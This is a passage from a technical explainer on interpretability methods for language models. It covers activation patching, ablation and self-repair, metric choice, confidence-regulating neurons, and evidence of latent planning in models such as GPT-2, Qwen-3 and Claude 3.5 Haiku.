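This lens partly avoids the older faults. Its matrix corrects, at least on average, for directions that change between layers. The lens does not depend on fitting the output, and it can show words that the model isn't about to produce. But an average over prompts can hide a direction that raises a word in one context and lowers it in another, and a straight-line approximation of many layers may be poor for large changes. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model. A milder version of the Eiffel Tower problem also remains, since a direction for the tower that usually leads to " Paris" could appear as " Paris" before the model has looked up the city.

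The lens's bigger limitation as evidence for circuits is that it leaves out most of the residual stream. The part it can express accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. In its basic form, the lens also has entries only for single tokens, so a multi-token name like "Dursley" has no entry. The induction circuit depends on a record that "urs" came after "D", and that record may not correspond to any word.

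## Changing the model and measuring the probabilities again

A lens can show that " Paris" has a high probability at a middle layer, but not which head or neuron raised it. To find out, researchers change one part of the model, let the rest run as usual and measure the probabilities again. They can remove the part's contribution (ablation) or replace it with its value from a different prompt (activation patching).

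### How the two procedures work

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a single prompt, overwrites the component's output with a neutral value and compares the new prediction with the original. Using zero removes the component's average output, which later layers may depend on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeros and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This keeps information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies. If every reference prompt calls for a name, an attention head's average output can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name.

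Activation patching needs two prompts, preferably a minimal pair. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the first, the model processes the "clean" prompt and the researcher saves its internal values. In the second, it processes the "corrupted" prompt. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's value replaced by the saved one. The usual measure is how much of the clean behaviour returns:

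$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. In the invented acronym example, the logit of "U" minus that of "C" was 4 on the Union prompt and −2 on the Club prompt. If copying one head's output from the Union run into the Club run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the recovery is 3 divided by 6, or 50%. A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that lowers the difference scores below 0%.

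Repeating this for every layer and position gives a heat map that looks much like a logit-lens grid, but each cell comes from a separate experiment.

The components that the map can show depend on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with a sentence about the Louvre finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation finds the parts that deal with the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts has a recovery of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Ablation would reveal such a component but also flag parts that have nothing to do with landmarks.

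Researchers can also copy values in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the original direction denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the correct answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer on its own, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If both heads are necessary, denoising only one has no effect, but noising either one makes the prediction wrong.

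### The " an" neuron

In 2023, Miller and Neo used both a lens and patching to study how GPT-2 chooses between " a" and " an". The right article depends on the word after it, which the model has not written yet. Later work on Qwen-3 studies that dependence, whereas Miller and Neo looked for the part of the model that produces " an".

They had trouble finding a prompt where " an" was the most likely next token, so they gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, other continuations, such as " up", were more likely.

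Miller and Neo then used the logit lens to plot the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after each layer. For the first 30 layers or so, " a" had the higher logit. After the MLP in layer 31, the difference jumped towards " an".

For the patching, Miller and Neo changed "apple" to "lemon", which made " a" the better choice, and then restored the activations from the apple run one layer at a time. Two MLP layers stood out, layer 0 and layer 31. They disregarded layer 0 because it matters for almost anything GPT-2 does. Layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference. The neurons in an MLP layer don't affect one another, so Miller and Neo could also patch them one by one. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole layer, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing useful on balance.

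These results all came from one pair of prompts. As *PatchLens* points out, researchers normally sweep across many pairs as well as many layers and positions. Miller and Neo instead ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and recorded the neuron's activity. The more active the neuron was, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activity levels it always was. The dot product of the neuron's output weights with the vector for " an" was also far larger than with the vectors for the other tokens they compared. Because the final logits are dot products too, an active neuron 892 directly raises the logit of " an".

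In the same text, " an" occurred about 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times. Miller and Neo concluded that GPT-2 Large under-predicts " an". The counts don't quite show this, because they include only the positions where the model ranked " an" first. If the model gave " an" a probability of 0.2 at 60,000 positions, those probabilities would add up to 12,000, matching the number of occurrences, and " an" might still never rank first. Comparing the summed probabilities with the number of occurrences would settle the question. The counts do explain why a suitable prompt was so hard to find.

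### Why the lens plot and the patching disagree

On the lens plot, layer 31 seems to account for all of the difference, yet patching it recovers only half. A commenter noticed that the layer appeared to add about 1.5 while the neuron added only about 0.4. Miller and Neo replied that the graphs have different scales, since the lens plot is in logits and the patching results are fractions of the gap between the two prompts. They were not sure why patching recovered only half, but suggested that a later layer, such as the MLP in layer 33, might add to the logit for " a" on the lemon prompt regardless of what happens in layer 31.

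Invented numbers show how this could work. Each entry is a contribution to the lead of " an" over " a".

| Part of the model | Apple prompt | Lemon prompt | Lemon prompt, layer 31's MLP patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything before layer 31's MLP | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Layer 31's MLP | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything after it | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

The lens plot follows the first column and shows a jump of 1.5, which is more than the final lead. But the layer also adds 0.5 on the lemon prompt, so patching it changes the lead by only 1.0. The full gap between the prompts is 2.0, so the recovery is 50%. Most of the rest comes from later layers, which still have access to "lemon" at its own position. In a real model, the patch may also change what those layers add. The lens plot and patching need not give the same share, because the lens plot describes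 one run and patching measures the difference between two.

Other commenters raised doubts about the neuron itself. One asked whether the pair " a" and " an" was a lucky pick from many similar tasks, which would make the result less surprising. Miller and Neo said it was the first thing they tried, in a 48-hour hackathon. They agreed that patching shows the neuron's importance only for that prompt, which is why they added evidence from the wider text and the weights.

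Another commenter objected to the raw dot product because one can often shrink a neuron's output weights and enlarge its input weights with little change in the result. Miller and Neo preferred the dot product because it gives the neuron's effect on the logit for a given level of activity, but accepted that a score that includes the input weights might be better. A third commenter pointed out that " an" isn't always the article. If the tokeniser splits " antagonistic" into " an" and "tagonistic", the same token begins that word, so counts of " an" could mix two behaviours, though the second is unlikely in the apple prompt.

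Miller and Neo also looked briefly at the neuron's input weights. These pointed towards " an" too, though less strongly than the output weights. They suspected that the neuron partly amplifies a signal for " an" from earlier layers.

### From a logit difference to 26 heads

Miller and Neo modelled their prompts on the study by Wang and colleagues, which traced a whole circuit in GPT-2 Small. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high. The correct name was more likely than the other name in 99.3% of examples, but its average probability was only 49%.

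*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model is 79.7% accurate on this task. The prompts may differ, but the scoring could also explain much of the gap, because the 99.3% figure was calculated by comparing only the two names and leaving out every other word. The logit difference is still the right measure for finding the heads that determine which of the two names is more probable.

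Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method called path patching. It lets a changed value affect only a chosen destination, rather than everything downstream as in ordinary patching, so it separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They replaced each head's output with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only the logits. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

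At the end of the sentence, the first three heads attend mainly to " Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues then searched for the earlier heads that made them attend to " Mary" rather than " John", found four, and repeated the search for those four. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
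| Previous-token heads | Token after the first " John" | Record that " John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second " John" | Find the first " John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Second " John" | Pass on the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Last token | Turn the name movers' attention away from " John" |
| Name movers | Last token | Attend to " Mary" and raise its logit |
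| Negative name movers | Last token | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Last token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first " John", which is surprising because induction heads normally predict whatever followed an earlier token. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the position from that of the name by patching in outputs from other sentences. Changing the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%.

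Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that should make the model fail. If the model avoids names that occur twice, mentioning Mary a second time should make it less likely to predict Mary. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time. This happened only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these inputs without knowing the circuit. The result is still good evidence for the circuit, because the prediction came from the proposed mechanism and could have been wrong.

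The account leaves out the MLP layers, and the study does not explain their role. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm to the behaviour, but removing all of those layers together destroyed it. Faithfulness tests measure how well the 26 heads reproduce the full model on their own.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. They ran path patching again on the altered model, found that other heads were doing the copying, and identified the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and the others had attended to both names equally or followed " John".

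An ablation that barely changes a probability doesn't show that the component contributed nothing, because other components can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which the rest of the model made up about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that adds 3 to a logit would then seem to add only 0.9. An effect of that size is often still visible, but ranking heads by ablation becomes unreliable, particularly if the model compensates more for some heads than for others.

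Backup heads are also hard to find by removing heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers already removed. The chance that a known backup head ranked above one of the other heads rose from 0.60, not much better than guessing, to 0.94. Removing each head on its own from the intact model would therefore have missed most of the backup heads.

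Later work suggests several causes of self-repair, some of which involve no backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, traces part of it to the final layer normalisation. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution. They isolated this effect in a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In that model the MLP doesn't read the output of the attention heads in its own layer, so only the normalisation could compensate for the missing head.

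*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL lowered the output by 0.97 logits less than the sum of those heads' contributions. Changes in other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 logits of the difference. The rest came from normalisation and from heads that normally suppress a token the model is about to copy. Those heads had less to suppress once the copying weakened.

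That last cause may be more general. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of what looks like repair comes from components that oppose each other all the time. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the lead of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 1, leaving a lead of 2. Removing the first neuron also removes the opposition, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. The model seems to have repaired a third of the damage, although no component switched on to compensate.

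To tell opposition from a backup that switches on, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal by degrees. Their four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried over half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each downstream unit $r$:

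$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is reversed. The term $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution without the signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its opposition shrinks steadily as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that activates only after a failure would stay flat and then jump.

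Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the values at new settings fairly well. In the circuit for John and Mary, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the line, all as counterweights. These results make a steady response more plausible than a switch, at least for these tasks. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights, 52 of 81, is weak evidence about models in general. The line also holds only within the range of values that normally occur, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

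Either explanation has much the same consequence for interpreting an ablation result. The change in the output is the component's own effect plus the response of everything downstream, and one measurement can't separate them.

### How the metric changes the verdict

The result of an intervention also depends on which number the researcher compares. Suppose the corrupted run, about the Colosseum, gives " Paris" a logit of 0 and " Rome" a logit of 4, and all other tokens together count as much as one token with a logit of 3. The probability of " Paris" is then 0.013. The table shows four imaginary patches.

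| Effect of the patch | Change in probability of " Paris" | Change in its log-probability | Change in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raises " Paris" by 2 | +0.077 | +1.9 | +2 |
| Lowers " Rome" by 2 | +0.022 | +1.0 | +2 |
| Raises both cities by 2 | +0.004 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Lowers " Paris" by 2 | −0.011 | −2.0 | −2 |

On a heat map of probabilities, only the first patch would stand out. The last patch is just as strong, but it would barely show because the probability of " Paris" was already so low before the patch.

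Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem with head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. They replaced the second " John" with " Mary", patched each head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The corrupted prompt gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 cut-off, and went undetected, although they detected it easily with the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and neither negative head could be detected.

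The metric can also change where an effect seems to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts about subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have drawn a much firmer conclusion about where the model looks up the fact.

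Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Log-probability avoids much of this problem, but it barely changes once the right answer is nearly certain. It also can't distinguish a patch that makes " Paris" more likely from one that makes every city more likely. Ranks and accuracy change only when a threshold is crossed, so using them can lead researchers to attribute the combined effect of many components to one small contributor.

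The logit difference can also give credit to a patch that simply breaks the model. Suppose the clean prompt gives a difference of 4 and the corrupted one −4. If a patch leaves the model with no preference for either city, the difference moves to 0 and the recovery is 50%. The figure for neuron 892 is uncomfortably close to that, but its output weights show that it raises " an" and doesn't merely disturb the preference for " a". Without such evidence, researchers should look at the two logits or log-probabilities separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. They recommend computing several metrics for every experiment, since this takes almost no extra work, and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

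In more recent work, Ahmad and colleagues calculate the logit difference from groups of words. They compare the average logit of words for the right verdict with the average for words for the wrong one, so the result depends less on a single token.

The method of corrupting the prompt matters at least as much. Some early studies added random noise to the subject's token vectors instead of swapping in another subject. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Noise seems to take the model outside the conditions it was trained for. On ordinary prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, and swapping the names switched their target. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half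 of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the names were swapped. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever possible.

### Neurons that change confidence but not content

Some components change the probabilities without favouring any particular answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds in the last MLP layer.

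An entropy neuron works through the final normalisation. It writes a large vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so it directly adds almost nothing to any logit. But the vector increases the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation scales the stream down more, which shrinks the logits. If this halves the toy model's logits of 3, 2 and 1 for " an", " a" and " the", the probability of " an" falls from 0.67 to 0.51 and the order stays the same. A sampling temperature of 2 would have the same effect, but the model does this internally and can vary it from token to token.

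To confirm that entropy neurons act through the normalisation's scale, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the scale frozen at its original value. Freezing the scale removed much of the effect of ablating entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no real difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Llama 2 7B. Direct logit attribution would miss these neurons because it uses the scale from the original run.

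Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they prevented neuron 11.2378 from rising above its average activity in the first half. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activity close to its level before the repeat, so these heads both help to predict the next token and activate a neuron that limits confidence in the prediction. Limiting confidence raises the loss slightly when the copy continues as expected and lowers it a lot when it doesn't.

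A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. One such neuron in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model brings predictions closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

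Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons complicate the search for a circuit. If a patch makes " Mary" less likely, it may have changed the choice of name or only the model's confidence. Measuring logit differences doesn't fully solve this, because an entropy neuron shrinks them too. A token-frequency neuron also shifts the difference between " a" and " an", since " a" is more common. Researchers can check whether the patch changes the order of the top tokens and whether its effect remains when the normalisation's scale is frozen.

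### What a restored prediction leaves open

Changing a component can provide evidence that it affects the prediction, which no display of an unchanged model can do. Neuron 892 tends to be active before " an", and changing it on the lemon prompt makes the model more likely to predict " an". But this is often evidence about only the end of a circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with " Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of " Prize". On a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings " Prize" back, because its saved value already includes the effect of the head in the clean run. Restoring only the head has no effect, since "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restores components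 would find the neuron and miss the head.

The same could be true of the apple prompt. Patching suggested that layer 26's attention brings information about "apple" to the word "picked", but nobody traced the steps from there to neuron 892. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied the attention heads that feed into neurons like this one. For each neuron, they found the texts that activated it most and the heads whose outputs best matched its input weights. Some heads seemed to specialise. The neuron for "number" responded to one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and to another in phrases like "passport number".

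Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict its activity on new texts from the description alone. For GPT-2 Large, the average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. So for most heads the descriptions were of little use, even though the neurons these heads feed are among the easiest in the model to interpret.

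## Evidence that a model prepares for a word it has not yet written

GPT-2 Large gives " an" a high probability in the apple-tree sentence before it has written "apple", and neuron 892 helps raise that probability. Most people would call this planning if the model had already selected "apple" at that point, but it may only have learned that " an" suits sentences about apple trees.

The claim that a model plans can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The table uses a couplet in which the first line ends in "grab it" and the model writes a second line ending in "rabbit".

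| Claim | Meaning for the couplet | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The later word is predictable | The model's internal values at the line break are enough to predict "rabbit" | Train a decoder on these values and try it on new couplets |
| An internal trace causes the word | Something at the line break stands for "rabbit" and makes the line end that way | Suppress or replace the trace and let the model continue |
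| The trace also shapes the words before it | The same trace leads the model to write "like a starving", which makes "rabbit" fit | Check whether the words in between change to suit the new ending |

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model does latent planning only if it meets the conditions in both of the last two rows. "Latent" means that the model doesn't write its plan out. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

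Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning, but probably not backward planning, because the model can write "is" without representing which city comes next.

### Predicting a later word from the model's internals

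Hanna and Ameisen use the sequence "0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12" to show that successful decoding doesn't imply planning. When a model has read as far as 6, a decoder trained on its internal values at that point could predict the 12 perfectly, because 12 always comes three steps after 6 in this sequence. But the model doesn't need to represent 12 yet, since it can add 2 to the latest number each time.

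A careless intervention could mislead in the same way. Erasing the "6" might well prevent the model from writing 12, but only because the model would have lost track of its position in the sequence. A plan for 12 would have to influence the 8 and the 10, and the sequence can be written without any such influence.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a single position reveals about later tokens in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers tried to recover "York" as well as "New" from the internal vector at "in".

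They first trained linear decoders, much like a tuned lens for a later position. Their best method used GPT-J itself as the decoder. They ran the model on ten artificial token vectors, replaced the internal vector at the last one with the vector saved from "in", and let the remaining layers run. They had trained the ten vectors to make the model reproduce the original continuation after this replacement.

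With vectors from the middle layers, this method predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy. A table of word pairs counted in 900,000 documents reached 20.1%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how confident GPT-J was in its next token:

| GPT-J's confidence in the next token | Accuracy on the token after it |
| --- | --- |
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

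These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the harder text. The second run also received the tokens between the saved position and the one to be predicted, so its input already included "New" when it predicted "York". Many phrases are easy to complete once their first words are given, and a 6-billion-parameter model can complete far more of them than a table of word pairs can.

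Moving the vector into a different run is an intervention, but it shows only that the vector can lead to "York" in a prompt designed to elicit that word. GPT-J may not use that information in the original sentence, where it can instead look back at "Madison Square Garden" once it has written "New". Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues don't call their result planning.

According to Hanna and Ameisen, Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to predict properties of the coming text from the models' representations of the prompt. They say Dong and colleagues treated the probes' success as evidence of planning.

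Hanna and Ameisen repeated one version of the experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. They measured the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

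They then tested whether the model used the information the probe had found. At the last token of one prompt, they replaced the values at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The effect was larger in Llama-3 8B than in some other models. The result doesn't rule out planning elsewhere in the prompt, because the unchanged earlier tokens may have carried the same information.

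The stories also show little sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and those adjectives would suit many animals. The probe may have worked because certain opening sentences tend to lead to certain animals.

### Claude's rabbit

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

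Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written a word of the second line. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". This is evidence that the model planned ahead rather than looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, because the features were active several tokens before the rhyme and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending.

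The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", testing this change at different tokens. The final word's probability changed only when they did this at the line break, not at later tokens.

The researchers also looked for backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to lead to a planned ending. At the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated a group of features for comparisons, which are often active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku instead used wording that led to "habit". When they injected another word and had Haiku rewrite the whole line, the result often made sense with its new ending. For instance, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

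In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that the line break can control the ending, but a model might respond to a strong artificial signal that it doesn't normally produce. Suppressing the "rabbit" features that Haiku had activated by itself gives better evidence of what it usually does. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan.

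### Choosing between " a" and " an" in Qwen-3

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's internals, so later studies used open models. Hanna and Ameisen chose the Qwen-3 family because it offers the same design in several sizes. They began with a task that requires planning one word ahead instead of a line of verse. The expected continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", so a model has to predict the noun before it can choose the right article.

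Hanna and Ameisen's dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 need " a" and 105 need " an". Each prompt starts with one completed example to show the format. A model that always answered " a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report recall separately for each article. Recall for " an" is the share of cases needing " an" in which the model predicts it.

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of " a" | Recall of " an" |
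| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Above 0.8 | 0 (they always predict " a") |
| 4B and 8B | Above 0.8 | In between, rising with size |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models produced the expected noun with moderate accuracy, so ignorance of the nouns doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures. A second task gives clearer evidence. If there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the model should write that there "is 1" dog, but small models wrote "are 1", getting the subtraction right and the verb wrong.

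Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look inside the models. A transcoder replaces one MLP layer and is trained to reproduce its output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any given text. Researchers can then draw a graph showing which features activate others and which tokens they ultimately make more likely.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph for the accountant prompt contains features for accounting at the word "is", before the article. These activate features that promote the word "accountant", which then activate features for saying " a" or " an". The graph therefore includes the noun that the article depends on, a step missing from the explanation of neuron 892.

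Hanna and Ameisen then searched for such features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the logit of the expected noun (or its first part) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. A feature's top ten texts can be misleading, as they were for BERT's neurons, so the evidence depends mainly on what happened when the researchers changed these features.

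The researchers set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. In cases that needed " an", zeroing the features lowered the probability of " an", and boosting them raised it a lot, including in the 4B and 8B models. In cases that needed " a", neither change had much effect.

The difference makes sense if " a" is the default. A model with no information about the coming noun can still write " a" and usually be right, so it needs the planning features only to override that default. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them never helped the way boosting the planning features had.

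A simpler explanation to rule out is that the output direction of the "accountant" feature also happens to point towards " an". Boosting the feature would then raise the logit of " an" directly. If another part of the model raised both " a" and " an" whenever the sentence called for an article, that small increase could be enough to decide between them.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated their changes to the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only the planning features' direct effect on the output. Zeroing the planning features did less damage than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore passes through later features, such as those for saying " a" or " an". This is the main reason to call the result backward planning rather than a coincidental alignment of directions.

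Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that it has started to spell. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of features appear before "is 1 dog", which the model is unlikely to treat as a single word. "There is 1" is a common enough phrase that this reply doesn't rule out the objection. But the number depends on a subtraction, and the model must have some information about the answer before it can choose "is". Either way, the model has information about the noun or number before it writes the word that has to agree with it.

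The ability doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the model must choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, recall of "la" stayed at or below 0.6 in every model, and changing the planning features had little effect, seemingly mainly because few of them were active. The shortage may reflect Qwen-3's weaker Spanish, but it also suggests that the models learn this kind of planning separately for each task.

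### Rhyming without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen had the largest Qwen-3 model write the first lines of 985 couplets and asked each model to complete them. The larger models produced a true rhyme more than half of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so about 60% of the time. Its accuracy was about 80% when vowel-only rhymes such as "craze" and "page" also counted.

In the feature graphs for successful rhymes, Qwen shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Later in that line, features that detect its approaching end become active and lead the model to attend to the end of the first line. There it picks up features for the rhyme's sound, such as "-ayed", which eventually raise the logit of a word like "laid". When the researchers activated the end-detecting features too early, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens ahead of time.

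Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from another poem. The 8B and 14B models then rhymed with the new sound in about 40% of cases, compared with their usual rhyming rate of 60% or less. The words before the rhyme also changed, which might seem enough to show backward planning.

But a change in those words doesn't show that they set up the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the final word from both the original line and the changed one, then steered the model towards the new sound as it completed each. If the changed line had set up that sound, the model should have produced the rhyme more often there. It produced the rhyme about equally often on both.

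In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific word shortly before that word appeared, such as "night" before "in the night". Boosting these features in unrelated children's stories often produced the word, and sometimes the whole phrase it normally appears in, though the effect depended on the strength of the boost. This might be planning over three or four tokens.

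In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied a wider range of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to find where in the text the rhyme information is located. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. The probes did much better in couplets, and in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

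They then patched activations at one position at a time, using pairs of first lines with different rhymes, and counted how often the model switched to the other line's rhyme. The table shows the results for patching all layers at once, with each figure based on 100 completions.

| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
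| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Both of its figures are high because the line break comes after the last word and can receive information from the values copied there. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30, while the line break gained influence and peaked at 63% in layer 33. They traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying what these heads had carried from the last word to the line break reproduced about 90% of the peak effect, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

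By contrast, the larger Qwen and Llama models show that decoding can mislead. A probe can read the rhyme at the line break in these models too, but they still get it from the last word of the first line. The information may be at the line break only because the model attends to the rhyme word from there. This agrees with the late look-up that Hanna and Ameisen found in smaller Qwen models. Ma and Rui also cite Maar and colleagues (2026), who used a different intervention and found the same pattern in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

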